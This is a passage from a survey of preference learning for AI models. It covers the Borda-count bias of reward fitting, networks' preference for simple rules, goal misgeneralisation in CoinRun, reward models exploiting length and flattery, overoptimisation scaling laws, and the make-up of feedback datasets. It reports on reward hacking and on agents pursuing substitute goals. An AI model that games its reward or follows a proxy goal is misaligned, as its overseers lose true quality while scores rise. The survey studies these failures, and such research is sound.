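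Their main theorem shows that standard fitting on such data produces scores that rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally common, and that the model can give each answer any score.

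As an example, take three answers to a medical question. A gives direct advice, B gives advice with caveats and C refuses to advise. The raters fall into three groups:

- 40% prefer A to B and B to C.
- 15% want direct advice or none, so they prefer A to C and C to B.
- 45% are cautious and prefer B to C and C to A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
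|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct advice | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.71 |
| B: advice with caveats | 45% | – | 85% | 65% | 0.99 |
| C: refusal | 45% | 15% | – | 30% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B gets the highest score. This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win probabilities add up to the same total as its observed ones. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the totals, and B has the highest total. The model predicts that B beats A 57% of the time, but the actual rate is 45%.

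Without answer C in the data, A would win. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which others the developers include. Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the first group pretended to prefer C to B, the counts would be 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C, and A, the group's favourite, would win. An ordinary election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give an enormous number of answers, which change as training proceeds. Dai and Fleisig pointed out this difference, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) later drew attention to it.

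Comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank answers by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose one point each when they read about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$ points, but raters prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons. If the low-income students gained only two points, the average would be −0.4, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such labels, however many there are. Standard fitting recovers it if the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every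 answer.

They propose predicting a range of scores for each answer, to show where raters disagree. They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of *jailbreak* prompts, which people design to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model that predicted a range, and ranked answers by the low end of it, preferred the harmful answer for 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. When answers are ranked by the low end, a low score from one group or on one standard can outweigh high scores from the others. That suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but in the Pell Grant example it could lead the chatbot either to mention the grant or to leave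 it out, depending on whose loss is larger.

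## Experiments on which rule a network learns when several fit

To test whether a network learned the intended rule, researchers need to know what that rule was, so in controlled experiments they choose it themselves. They label data with a chosen rule, or reward a chosen goal, and then examine the trained network on cases where that target disagrees with others that fit the training data. A preference for short rules can matter here only if networks have one, and standard training does not measure the length of a rule.

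### Whether networks favour short rules

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Seven bits form 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 answers, and there are about $3\times10^{38}$ such strings. The team measured a function's complexity by how far Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns, can shorten its string. This measure ranges from very low for a function that always answers "yes" to very high for one whose answers look random.

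Random networks favour simple functions, as described earlier, but this need not explain why trained networks generalise. Researchers could not test whether it does because they could not change the strength of this preference much. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which works in networks with a certain activation function (the function each unit applies to its input). They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the inputs until every training answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among the functions that fit does no better than chance on this test, as in the opening section's count. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets.

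The weakly biased networks show how strong the bias toward simple functions has to be. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. The strongly biased networks came close to this. In the weakly biased networks, each of the simplest functions still had about $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but complex functions are so numerous that the networks mostly computed those, and training did not correct this tendency.

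When only half the answers were known, the function that the strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the target. The bias that lets networks generalise therefore also leads them to shortcuts. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern on two standard image datasets using a rougher measure of complexity, though nobody can calculate the probabilities of individual functions for problems of that size. They tested only plain, fully connected networks, and suggest that recent progress in large language models is due in large part to further biases that training introduces.

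### Short rules that networks find hard

A rule can have a short description and still be hard for a network to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used parities, where the input is a string of $d$ bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones among a hidden half of those bits is odd. With 20 bits, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten that matter, so stating the rule takes fewer than 18 bits. If the inputs are random, each wrong choice has a one-half chance of matching each label, so 25 correct labels almost always rule out every choice but the right one.

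Networks need vastly more data, and the kind of network matters. Paren compared Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with multi-layer perceptrons, an older and simpler type. The Transformers coped better with noisy labels but struggled with long parities even with a lot of data, whereas the perceptrons kept improving with more data. In one comparison, a Transformer with twice the width, twice the training steps and 30 times as many examples did worse than the smaller one. Its accuracy on the training examples was also low, so it had not overfitted. It learned more slowly because it had more distinct examples and a limited number of steps. The difference between the architectures is harder to interpret, since the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation.

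The prequential code, which Marty and colleagues used to measure rules, gives a parity a long description. If a network predicts no better than chance until it has seen 8,000 labels, the code uses about 8,000 bits to encode those labels, although a person could state the rule in 18 bits. Because the two lengths can differ by a factor of hundreds, a rule like "prefer the correct answer" may be long for a reward model even though it is short in English.

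Low *sensitivity* is another candidate for the kind of simplicity Transformers are biased toward. Sensitivity is how often changing a single input bit changes the answer. Parities are maximally sensitive to the bits they depend on. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) added noise to the inputs instead of the labels and found that Transformers learned some functions and failed on others, which the paper attributes to their bias toward low sensitivity.

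After training, Transformers also favor simpler rules when several fit the same prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained them to continue sequences in which the next symbol depended either on the last symbol or on the last three. A three-symbol rule can reproduce any one-symbol rule exactly, so both kinds fit a sequence generated by a one-symbol rule. The Transformers used the one-symbol rule for these sequences. LSTMs, an older type of network, needed much more capacity to do so consistently.

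A network's preference for simple rules can be weakened. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) did this by learning new activation functions for particular datasets, which improved generalisation on some of them. The preference may be harder to change in people. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people kept preferring the simpler of two explanations even when that hurt their performance, while certain artificial networks did not.

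### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on a learner's choice between goals uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the same behaviour achieved both "get the coin" and "go right" in every level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general definition of this situation, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, on every training distribution, the same policies are optimal for both.

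When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still dodged the obstacles, so they had kept their skill but were using it for the wrong goal. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Agents trained from different random starting weights behaved the same way.

In a rerun in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Coins often lie on an agent's path, so the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

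Langosco and colleagues then measured how much coverage was needed to change this by placing the coin at random in a share of the training levels. Doing so in 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and larger shares improved it further. If an agent that ignores coins still reaches 55.5% of the randomly placed ones, then with 2% of coins moved it misses only about one coin in 112. Going right would therefore collect over 99% of the available reward, yet training still moved the agents away from that shortcut. In the rerun's 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000 levels. An ideal MDL learner would need far fewer, because rewards in this game contain no errors and a single moved coin refutes "go right". Marty and colleagues observed a related effect in their coloured digits, where networks switched from colour to shape on less data when colour disagreed with the label more often.

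The effect of separating cases also depends on where they lie. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though by then the cheese was often not in the corner itself. One explanation is that "go to the corner, then look around" works on all of these levels but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. In CoinRun, by contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

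Two further variants show how hard it is to predict which rule a network will learn by comparing how simple the rules seem to a person. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, although colour and shape take about equally many words to describe. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made them plentiful, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys was a step towards opening chests, and it led to reward more often in training because the shortage of keys limited how many chests the agents could open.

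*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeated the maze experiments, varying the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals. With every training mix, the agents did well where the goals agreed. Where the goals disagreed, low scores on the true goal came with high scores on the substitute, so the agents had not simply become confused.

### Language models and planted cues

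Agents in these games start from random weights, with no concept of a coin. A pretrained language model already has the concepts a designer cares about, and *Are magical categories relatively simple?* expressed the hope that this would make the intended rule easy to learn.

Experiments with restaurant reviews test that hope on a small scale. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model only on positive reviews that mention the restaurant's ambiance and negative reviews that don't. None of the 4,038 training reviews could therefore separate the rule "predict the review's sentiment" from the rule "predict positive if it mentions ambiance". Language models surely know what a positive review is before this training, but afterwards the model predicted positive sentiment when a review mentioned ambiance. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) planted similar cues in the training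 data of Llama 3 8B Instruct. As a countermeasure, telling the model in the training prompt that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment worked better than telling it how to rate them.

Pretraining doesn't ensure that a model learns the intended rule when the data contain no examples on which the competing rules disagree. It shortens the description of "the review is positive", but "the review mentions ambiance" already had a short description. A few counterexamples may or may not be enough for a pretrained model, though the CoinRun results suggest they could help a lot.

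Pretraining sometimes determines which rule a network learns in ways nobody planned. An earlier section described models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a solution that fits the narrow data equally well but leaves the model better behaved elsewhere. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong example. Such solutions may exist, since a failed search over schedules is only weak evidence against them, but ordinary training evidently does not reach them easily.

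Zhang and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity on particular test questions before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterward. Part of what a model does outside its fine-tuning data is therefore settled before it sees any of that data. In the theory's terms, this is the effect of the prior, which the researchers could partly infer from the network's internal activity.

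### Reward models that use the wrong features

When people's comparisons supply the reward, a mistaken goal can enter one step earlier, in the reward model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this systematically and identified three things that make it worse:

- irrelevant features that happen to go along with the preferences,
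- noise in the stated preferences,
- a learner that can observe only part of the situation.

All three fit the theory. Irrelevant features provide shortcuts, noise weakens the evidence against those shortcuts, and a learner without access to what the preference depends on has to rely on a proxy.

Tien and colleagues also found that optimising a mistaken reward drove the policy away from the situations in which the reward model had learned, and into ones where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem *reward confusion* and compares it to the agents that confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

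*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists length, flattery, discrimination and irrelevant concepts among the features that reward models for language models exploit in practice. It proves that a learner can separate such features from the relevant ones even without a label for the irrelevant ones. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who showed that inputs and labels alone cannot distinguish a real cause from a feature that occurs alongside it. The two results can both hold if the guarantee depends on assumptions about how texts arise that exclude Lin's example, but such assumptions are hard to check for real answers.

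Training reward models on edited answers gives indirect evidence of how much they rely on irrelevant features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) added pairs of answers that differ in one relevant quality to the training data, along with pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, which it labelled as ties. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety questions rose by 13.2%. Some of the gain could come from the additional data alone.

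### Reward models that agree in training and disagree elsewhere

When several rules fit the data, different training runs may produce different ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained reward models on the same comparisons and then optimised a language model against one of them. The language model's score rose on that reward model but not on another, so the gain came from something the comparisons did not determine.

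Disagreement of this kind is useful because it can be measured without knowing the correct target. One can train several models and give an answer a high score only if they agree that it deserves one. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such *ensembles* reduced the problem. Ensembles did better when their members differed in pretraining than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed of the final training. This would be expected if much of the choice between rules depends on pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues' predictions also suggest.

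However, ensembles did not eliminate the problem, because sometimes all the members made similar errors. Suppose that five reward models each overrate 2% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate a given bad answer about three times in a billion. If half of each model's errors come from a shortcut that all five have learned, all five overrate the same 1% of bad answers, and a search through 200 bad answers has an 87% chance of finding at least one of these. A preference for simple rules makes such shared errors likely, because it pushes every network towards the same shortcut. For example, five CoinRun agents trained from different random starts would all run past the coin.

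Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more varied or make them use fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that share most of the network between members, average the members' weights, or combine specialised parts. These methods can increase disagreement where the members' biases differ. If a feature misleads every member, however, these methods cannot make the members disagree about it. Only data that separate the feature from the target can.

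### How true quality rises and then falls

Optimisation against a flawed reward model improves the true quality of answers at first, because the reward model is right more often than not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this improvement stops. They used a fixed reward model, the *gold* model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller *proxy* models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a chatbot against a proxy. Because the gold model could score every answer, they could track true and apparent quality at the same time.

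They measured the amount of optimisation by $d = \sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the optimised and the starting chatbot. When the system draws many answers and keeps the best, the true gain follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and with reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors limit that rise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point, $d = \alpha/2\beta$ in the first case and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ in the second. The whole gain disappears when the divergence reaches four times its value at that point in the first case and about 7.4 times in the second. The proxy's score keeps rising meanwhile, so it doesn't show this decline.

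Keeping the best of $N$ answers gives a divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, true quality peaks at $d = 2$, which is equivalent to choosing from about 150 answers. The whole gain would be lost when choosing from about 24 million. Picking from a moderate number of answers is therefore a fairly mild form of optimisation, while reinforcement learning can go much further.

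Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let them predict the peak for other sizes. With reinforcement learning, they could keep $\alpha$ the same for all sizes, so that only $\beta$ varied. These runs used 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data, but found no equally clean rule for its effect.

The same curve appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the other formula, fitted about equally well, so the two can't be distinguished with these data. Models with less capacity, or less freedom to move from the starting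 model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that other features also contributed.

### What more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, take up the effect of data. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting chatbot is at most

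$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit holds because a policy that stays within divergence $K$ of one that contains no information about the rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Aouad and colleagues construct a case that reaches the bound up to a constant factor, even with random errors in the labels.

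The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. With $p = 1\%$, the data limit rises from $4.2\sigma$ for 300,000 comparisons to only $4.7\sigma$ for three million. It also implies that developers should let optimisation increase by only about 2.3 units of divergence for every tenfold increase in data.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. On that line, going from 300,000 to three million comparisons would improve peak quality by about 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000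 did. The pattern persisted when a third of the labels were reversed at random.

The experiment establishes slow growth more firmly than the exact law. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and it explained slightly more than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy, though $\sqrt{\ln M}$ did better for the larger proxies. The theory also fits the experiment only loosely. Taken literally, it predicts no gain on new prompts with new answers, since a comparison gives no information about any answer outside it. Real reward models generalise through shared features, so the "answers" in the theory would have to stand for recurring kinds of answer. The researchers also found each peak using the gold score, which a developer with human raters doesn't have.

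### A target made by another network

The gold model makes these measurements possible, but it also makes the problem easier. It is a neural network that reads the same text as the proxy and probably shares many of its biases, so some proxy of similar design can approximate it closely. Human preferences may be harder to approximate, so the measured rates at which quality rises and falls could be optimistic for human feedback. The general shape of the curves requires only a proxy that is right on ordinary answers and wrong on some unusual ones.

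The planted targets are even simpler. A coin, a corner or the sentiment of a review takes a few words to state, and each experiment has one main rival rule, which the researchers built in. These experiments are enough to show that a network can fit its training data well without learning the intended rule. But they don't show how many rival rules a real preference has or what share of real comparisons separates them, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is no guide to how a company should collect feedback.

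The gold-model experiments also leave out mistakes that raters share. Apart from random errors, the labels match the target by design, so rules 1 and 3 of the opening example are the same. If the gold model favored answers that repeated the myth about flowing glass, repeating it would count as a true improvement, and the measured curve would go up.

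## Measurements of real feedback, reward models and deployed systems

Researchers don't know the rule behind real feedback, so they can't check a reward model against it. They can measure how well short descriptions predict the labels, which distinctions the comparisons contain, and how the resulting systems behave. Short descriptions matter because the MDL bound guarantees a low error only for short rules. With 160,000 perfectly labelled comparisons, the rule can be at most about 2,300 bits long.

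### Preferences restated in five sentences

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) treat describing feedback as a compression problem. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a language model applies them to produce labels. Findeis and colleagues instead start with labels people have already given and look for a list of principles that reproduces them. A language model reads single comparisons and proposes principles that would explain each label, such as "select the more polite output". The program then merges near-duplicates, checks how often each principle picks the raters' choice, and keeps the five that match most often. A language model with these five principles in its prompt then labels new comparisons.

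One test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people. Findeis and colleagues took the majority label, derived the principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. They also repeated the test with every label reversed.

| Share of labels that GPT-4o reproduces | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asked only for the better answer | 72.6% | 26.9% |
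| Given the five principles | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| Asked for the better answer, then reversed | 28.0% | 72.3% |

On the original labels, the principles made GPT-4o slightly worse. GPT-4o already has something close to the majority's rule, so given the model, a description that gets 73% of these labels right takes almost no bits. This is partly because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on feedback from earlier human raters as well as on text. On the reversed labels, the principles helped a great deal, but reversing GPT-4o's own choices worked better. That reversal takes about one bit to describe, like the minus signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

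How well the same five principles describe the labels depends on which model applies them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given principles that GPT-4o had derived from the reversed labels, reproduced only 39.5% of those labels. In three of six runs on the original labels, the lists included a principle favouring wordy or redundant answers, while one list contained a principle favouring concise ones. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different lists can fit the labels equally well, and that raters may not have used any of the principles.

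A rule that predicts 73% of labels correctly compresses them only slightly. If its errors are spread evenly, recording which labels it gets wrong takes about 0.85 bits per label, which saves only about 0.15 bits compared with recording each label directly. The remaining 0.85 bits could be noise, or preferences that the rule misses.

### Thirty-two features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe feedback with features instead of principles. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one answer's list from the other's. They train a small network to rebuild that difference from 32 features, about four of which are active in any one comparison. A language model describes each feature in words, for example "uses emojis". Finally, they fit a formula that predicts the label from the features.

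The measure of success was AUC, the chance that the model gives A better odds in a random comparison that A won than in a random one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over seven datasets, the 32 features reached 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same labels reached 0.766, so the features account for about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets.

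Using 128 features did not improve the predictions. On one dataset it raised the number of clearly distinct features from 24 to 72, so the answers differed in many more ways than the labels measurably depended on. Where raters had explained their choices, one of the active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

But Movva and colleagues first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming. Correctness may largely determine the labels for such questions, and they doubted that their text representation captures it. The two-thirds figure therefore applies to the feedback where correctness matters least. A short list of features might do much worse on the rest, where a reward model has to distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones.

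### How many ways people differ

Another line of work looks for a small number of dimensions along which raters differ. Suppose a network turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers $e(x,y)$. The score that rater $u$ gives is then

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u,$$

where the columns of $V$ are $K$ directions that all raters share, and $w_u$ holds the $K$ weights of rater $u$. If $K$ is small, a newcomer's preferences take only a few comparisons to learn. *LoRe* (2025) proposed a model of this form for language models.

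Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that using more than six shared directions brought little improvement. Most of the labels came from language models playing the part of raters, so this is not direct evidence that human preferences vary in few dimensions. Their method requires different people to judge the same pair of answers, which almost never happens in PRISM, the dataset they used, so they generated 50 artificial judgements per prompt. The six directions may therefore reflect how language models simulate differences between people.

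They also ran a study with 28 volunteers. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Nobody saw answers tailored to a different person, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each rater's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, then tests what the deviations add. On 200 raters from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, an existing reward model predicted 64.0% of new labels correctly and the fitted model predicted 67.0%. Setting all personal deviations to zero changed the fitted model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. A direction fitted to one rater predicted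 that rater's labels and another rater's about equally well, and the same was true on PRISM.

The method can find personal differences when they are strong. For artificial raters with planted preferences, a rater's own direction outperformed another rater's by 40 percentage points. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that the method could still miss differences that are weaker or that the network represents in another way.

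Some personal differences do exist. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend. Fitting that one preference separately for each rater raised the AUC on the rater's other conversations by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations. This may have succeeded where the more general method found nothing because one number per rater is easier to estimate than a whole direction.

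The evidence for low-dimensional structure in human preferences is weaker than the literature suggests. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024), a theoretical paper, justifies its assumption of a few latent factors by citing empirical work that includes *LoRe*. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and the LoRe team told them privately that a bug in the released data processing had affected those figures. In the rerun, LoRe matched 99.5% of its training labels but only 61% of new ones, fewer than the reward model it started from.

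### The dispute over low-dimensional values

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay with a warning that its numbers are rough, argues that human motivation must be compressed because evolution could only influence behaviour through a small number of channels, and that this compression makes values learnable. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is encouraging, because lossy compression would produce it.

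The essay relies on a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, it is enough to observe

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated loss, $\delta$ the chance of failure, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ roughly the number of steps that matter. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives:

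| Features | About 10 steps | About 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 | 210 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that 1,000-dimensional values would be hopeless to learn. The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it gives a sufficient number of demonstrations and a learner may need far fewer. The formula also assumes that the learner has been given the right features.

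Commenters argued mainly about the features. One supporter cited emergent misalignment, where one or a few directions in a model's internal activity seem to control whether it behaves badly on many subjects. A critic replied that models probably also have only a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already contains the concept. The supporter largely accepted this and instead offered an upper limit based on model size, since some models that represent goodness fairly well fit into eight gigabytes along with everything else they have learned. That limit is 64 billion bits, which is far too loose to be useful in the MDL bound.

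The two sides are talking about different quantities. In Eldagla and colleagues' model, the preferences that all raters share form a single direction, but specifying that direction takes 4,096 numbers. At the precision from the earlier calculation for unknown numbers, that is about 30,000 bits, and the numbers have no meaning without the eight-billion-parameter network that computes the features.

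However, the number of dimensions matters for a pretrained learner, because it already has the features and only has to learn their weights. The essay's argument is then somewhat convincing, provided that the model's existing concept of goodness is the one people want. If the two differ slightly, a learner that only adjusts weights on existing features may never be able to express the difference.

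The critic also questioned the inference from evolution to values, arguing that a brain with a simple innate reward system can still learn complicated values from a complicated life, just as a network can learn complicated behaviour from a simple training objective.

The essay proposes a test: with about ten dimensions, rapid improvement in predictions should end after around 150 comparisons. In the gold-model experiment by Aouad and colleagues, quality kept rising slowly between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which doesn't look like a problem with ten unknowns. However, the labels came from a network, and the proxies also had to learn their features.

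### What a short rule can leave out

Suppose a distinction decides one comparison in 1,000. A rule that ignores it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which no published measure of compressibility would detect. At that rate, the distinction would matter for 10,000 of the ten million questions a chatbot might answer in a day. Compression weights each distinction by how often it decides a label, which need not be proportional to the damage from getting it wrong.

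Movva and colleagues found that changing a few labels can greatly change a reward model's behavior. Raters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) strongly dislike refusals, and when one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, they usually choose the one that complies. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would get 25%. The researchers then reversed up to 1,000 labels on comparisons between refusing and complying with harmful requests, in data from two releases that together had about 240,000 votes before filtering. With 1,000 labels reversed, the safety score rose to 46.2%, and the scores for mathematics, instruction following and the other categories stayed within their margins of error.

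### What the public datasets contain

The best-known preference datasets differ in who asked the questions, who or what wrote the answers, and how the answers in a pair typically differ. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, has about 160,000 training comparisons, and the calculations so far have used that number. The table combines descriptions from Findeis and colleagues and from Movva and colleagues.

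| Dataset | Size | Source of the answers | Typical differences between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 160,000 training comparisons | Anthropic's early assistants | Answering or asking back; refusing or complying |
| LMArena | Releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes | Many competing models | Formatting, refusals, sexual content |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 1,396 raters | 21 models | Tone, and whether the model engages with a contentious topic |
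| Community Alignment | 15,000 participants in five countries | One model asked for four answers with diverse values | Subject matter, such as optimism or sustainability |
| Reddit | Pairs of comments from many forums | People | Jokes, anecdotes and slang, or practical advice |

The raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the comparisons cover different things because the answers were generated differently. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 models and differ mostly in style and in willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model told to express diverse values, and they differ in content but have much the same style. Developers can check whether the answers in a pair ever differ on a given dimension, such as secular versus traditional values, before paying for any labels, because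 the check requires only the answers.

Some distinctions appear in feedback data only rarely. Findeis and colleagues had a language model check how often various principles were relevant to pairs of responses. A preference for overly lengthy answers was relevant to 97% of pairs in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. But in AlpacaEval, "lacks neutrality in political matters" was relevant to only about nine pairs (1.4%), and "assigns sole blame without context" to about five.

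A common cue is worth including in a compressed description of preferences even if it predicts them only weakly. Picking the overly long answer matches 57.1% of the relevant Chatbot Arena labels. This saves only 0.015 bits per label, but over 160,000 comparisons it saves more than 2,000 bits, far more than it takes to state the cue. Numbered lists are a stronger cue where they occur. In AlpacaEval, they were relevant to 12% of pairs, and the answer with the list won 73% of those.

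The Community Alignment dataset appears to contain a natural shortcut. Answers that emphasise sustainability win 34 percentage points less often than comparable ones. Three quarters of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question, as when someone asks for travel tips and the answer emphasises eco-friendly hotels, so raters were probably penalising irrelevance. The rule "avoid mentioning sustainability" fits these labels nearly as well as "avoid irrelevant content", but it would fail on questions about sustainability, and the dataset has few such questions to distinguish the two rules.

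HH-RLHF has a similar problem with uncertainty. Answers that express uncertainty or deflect the question win 14 percentage points less often. From this, a learner could infer either that it should help where it can or that it should never admit to not knowing. Movva and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

Preferences also conflict between datasets. Raters in HH-RLHF favour refusing violent or illegal requests, whereas in LMArena a refusal makes an answer 31 percentage points less likely to win. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets without labelling which one each comparison came from, so the origin becomes what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. These conflicts may help explain why reward models in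 the four-dataset connectivity test did worse on comparisons from another dataset.

### How often raters agree

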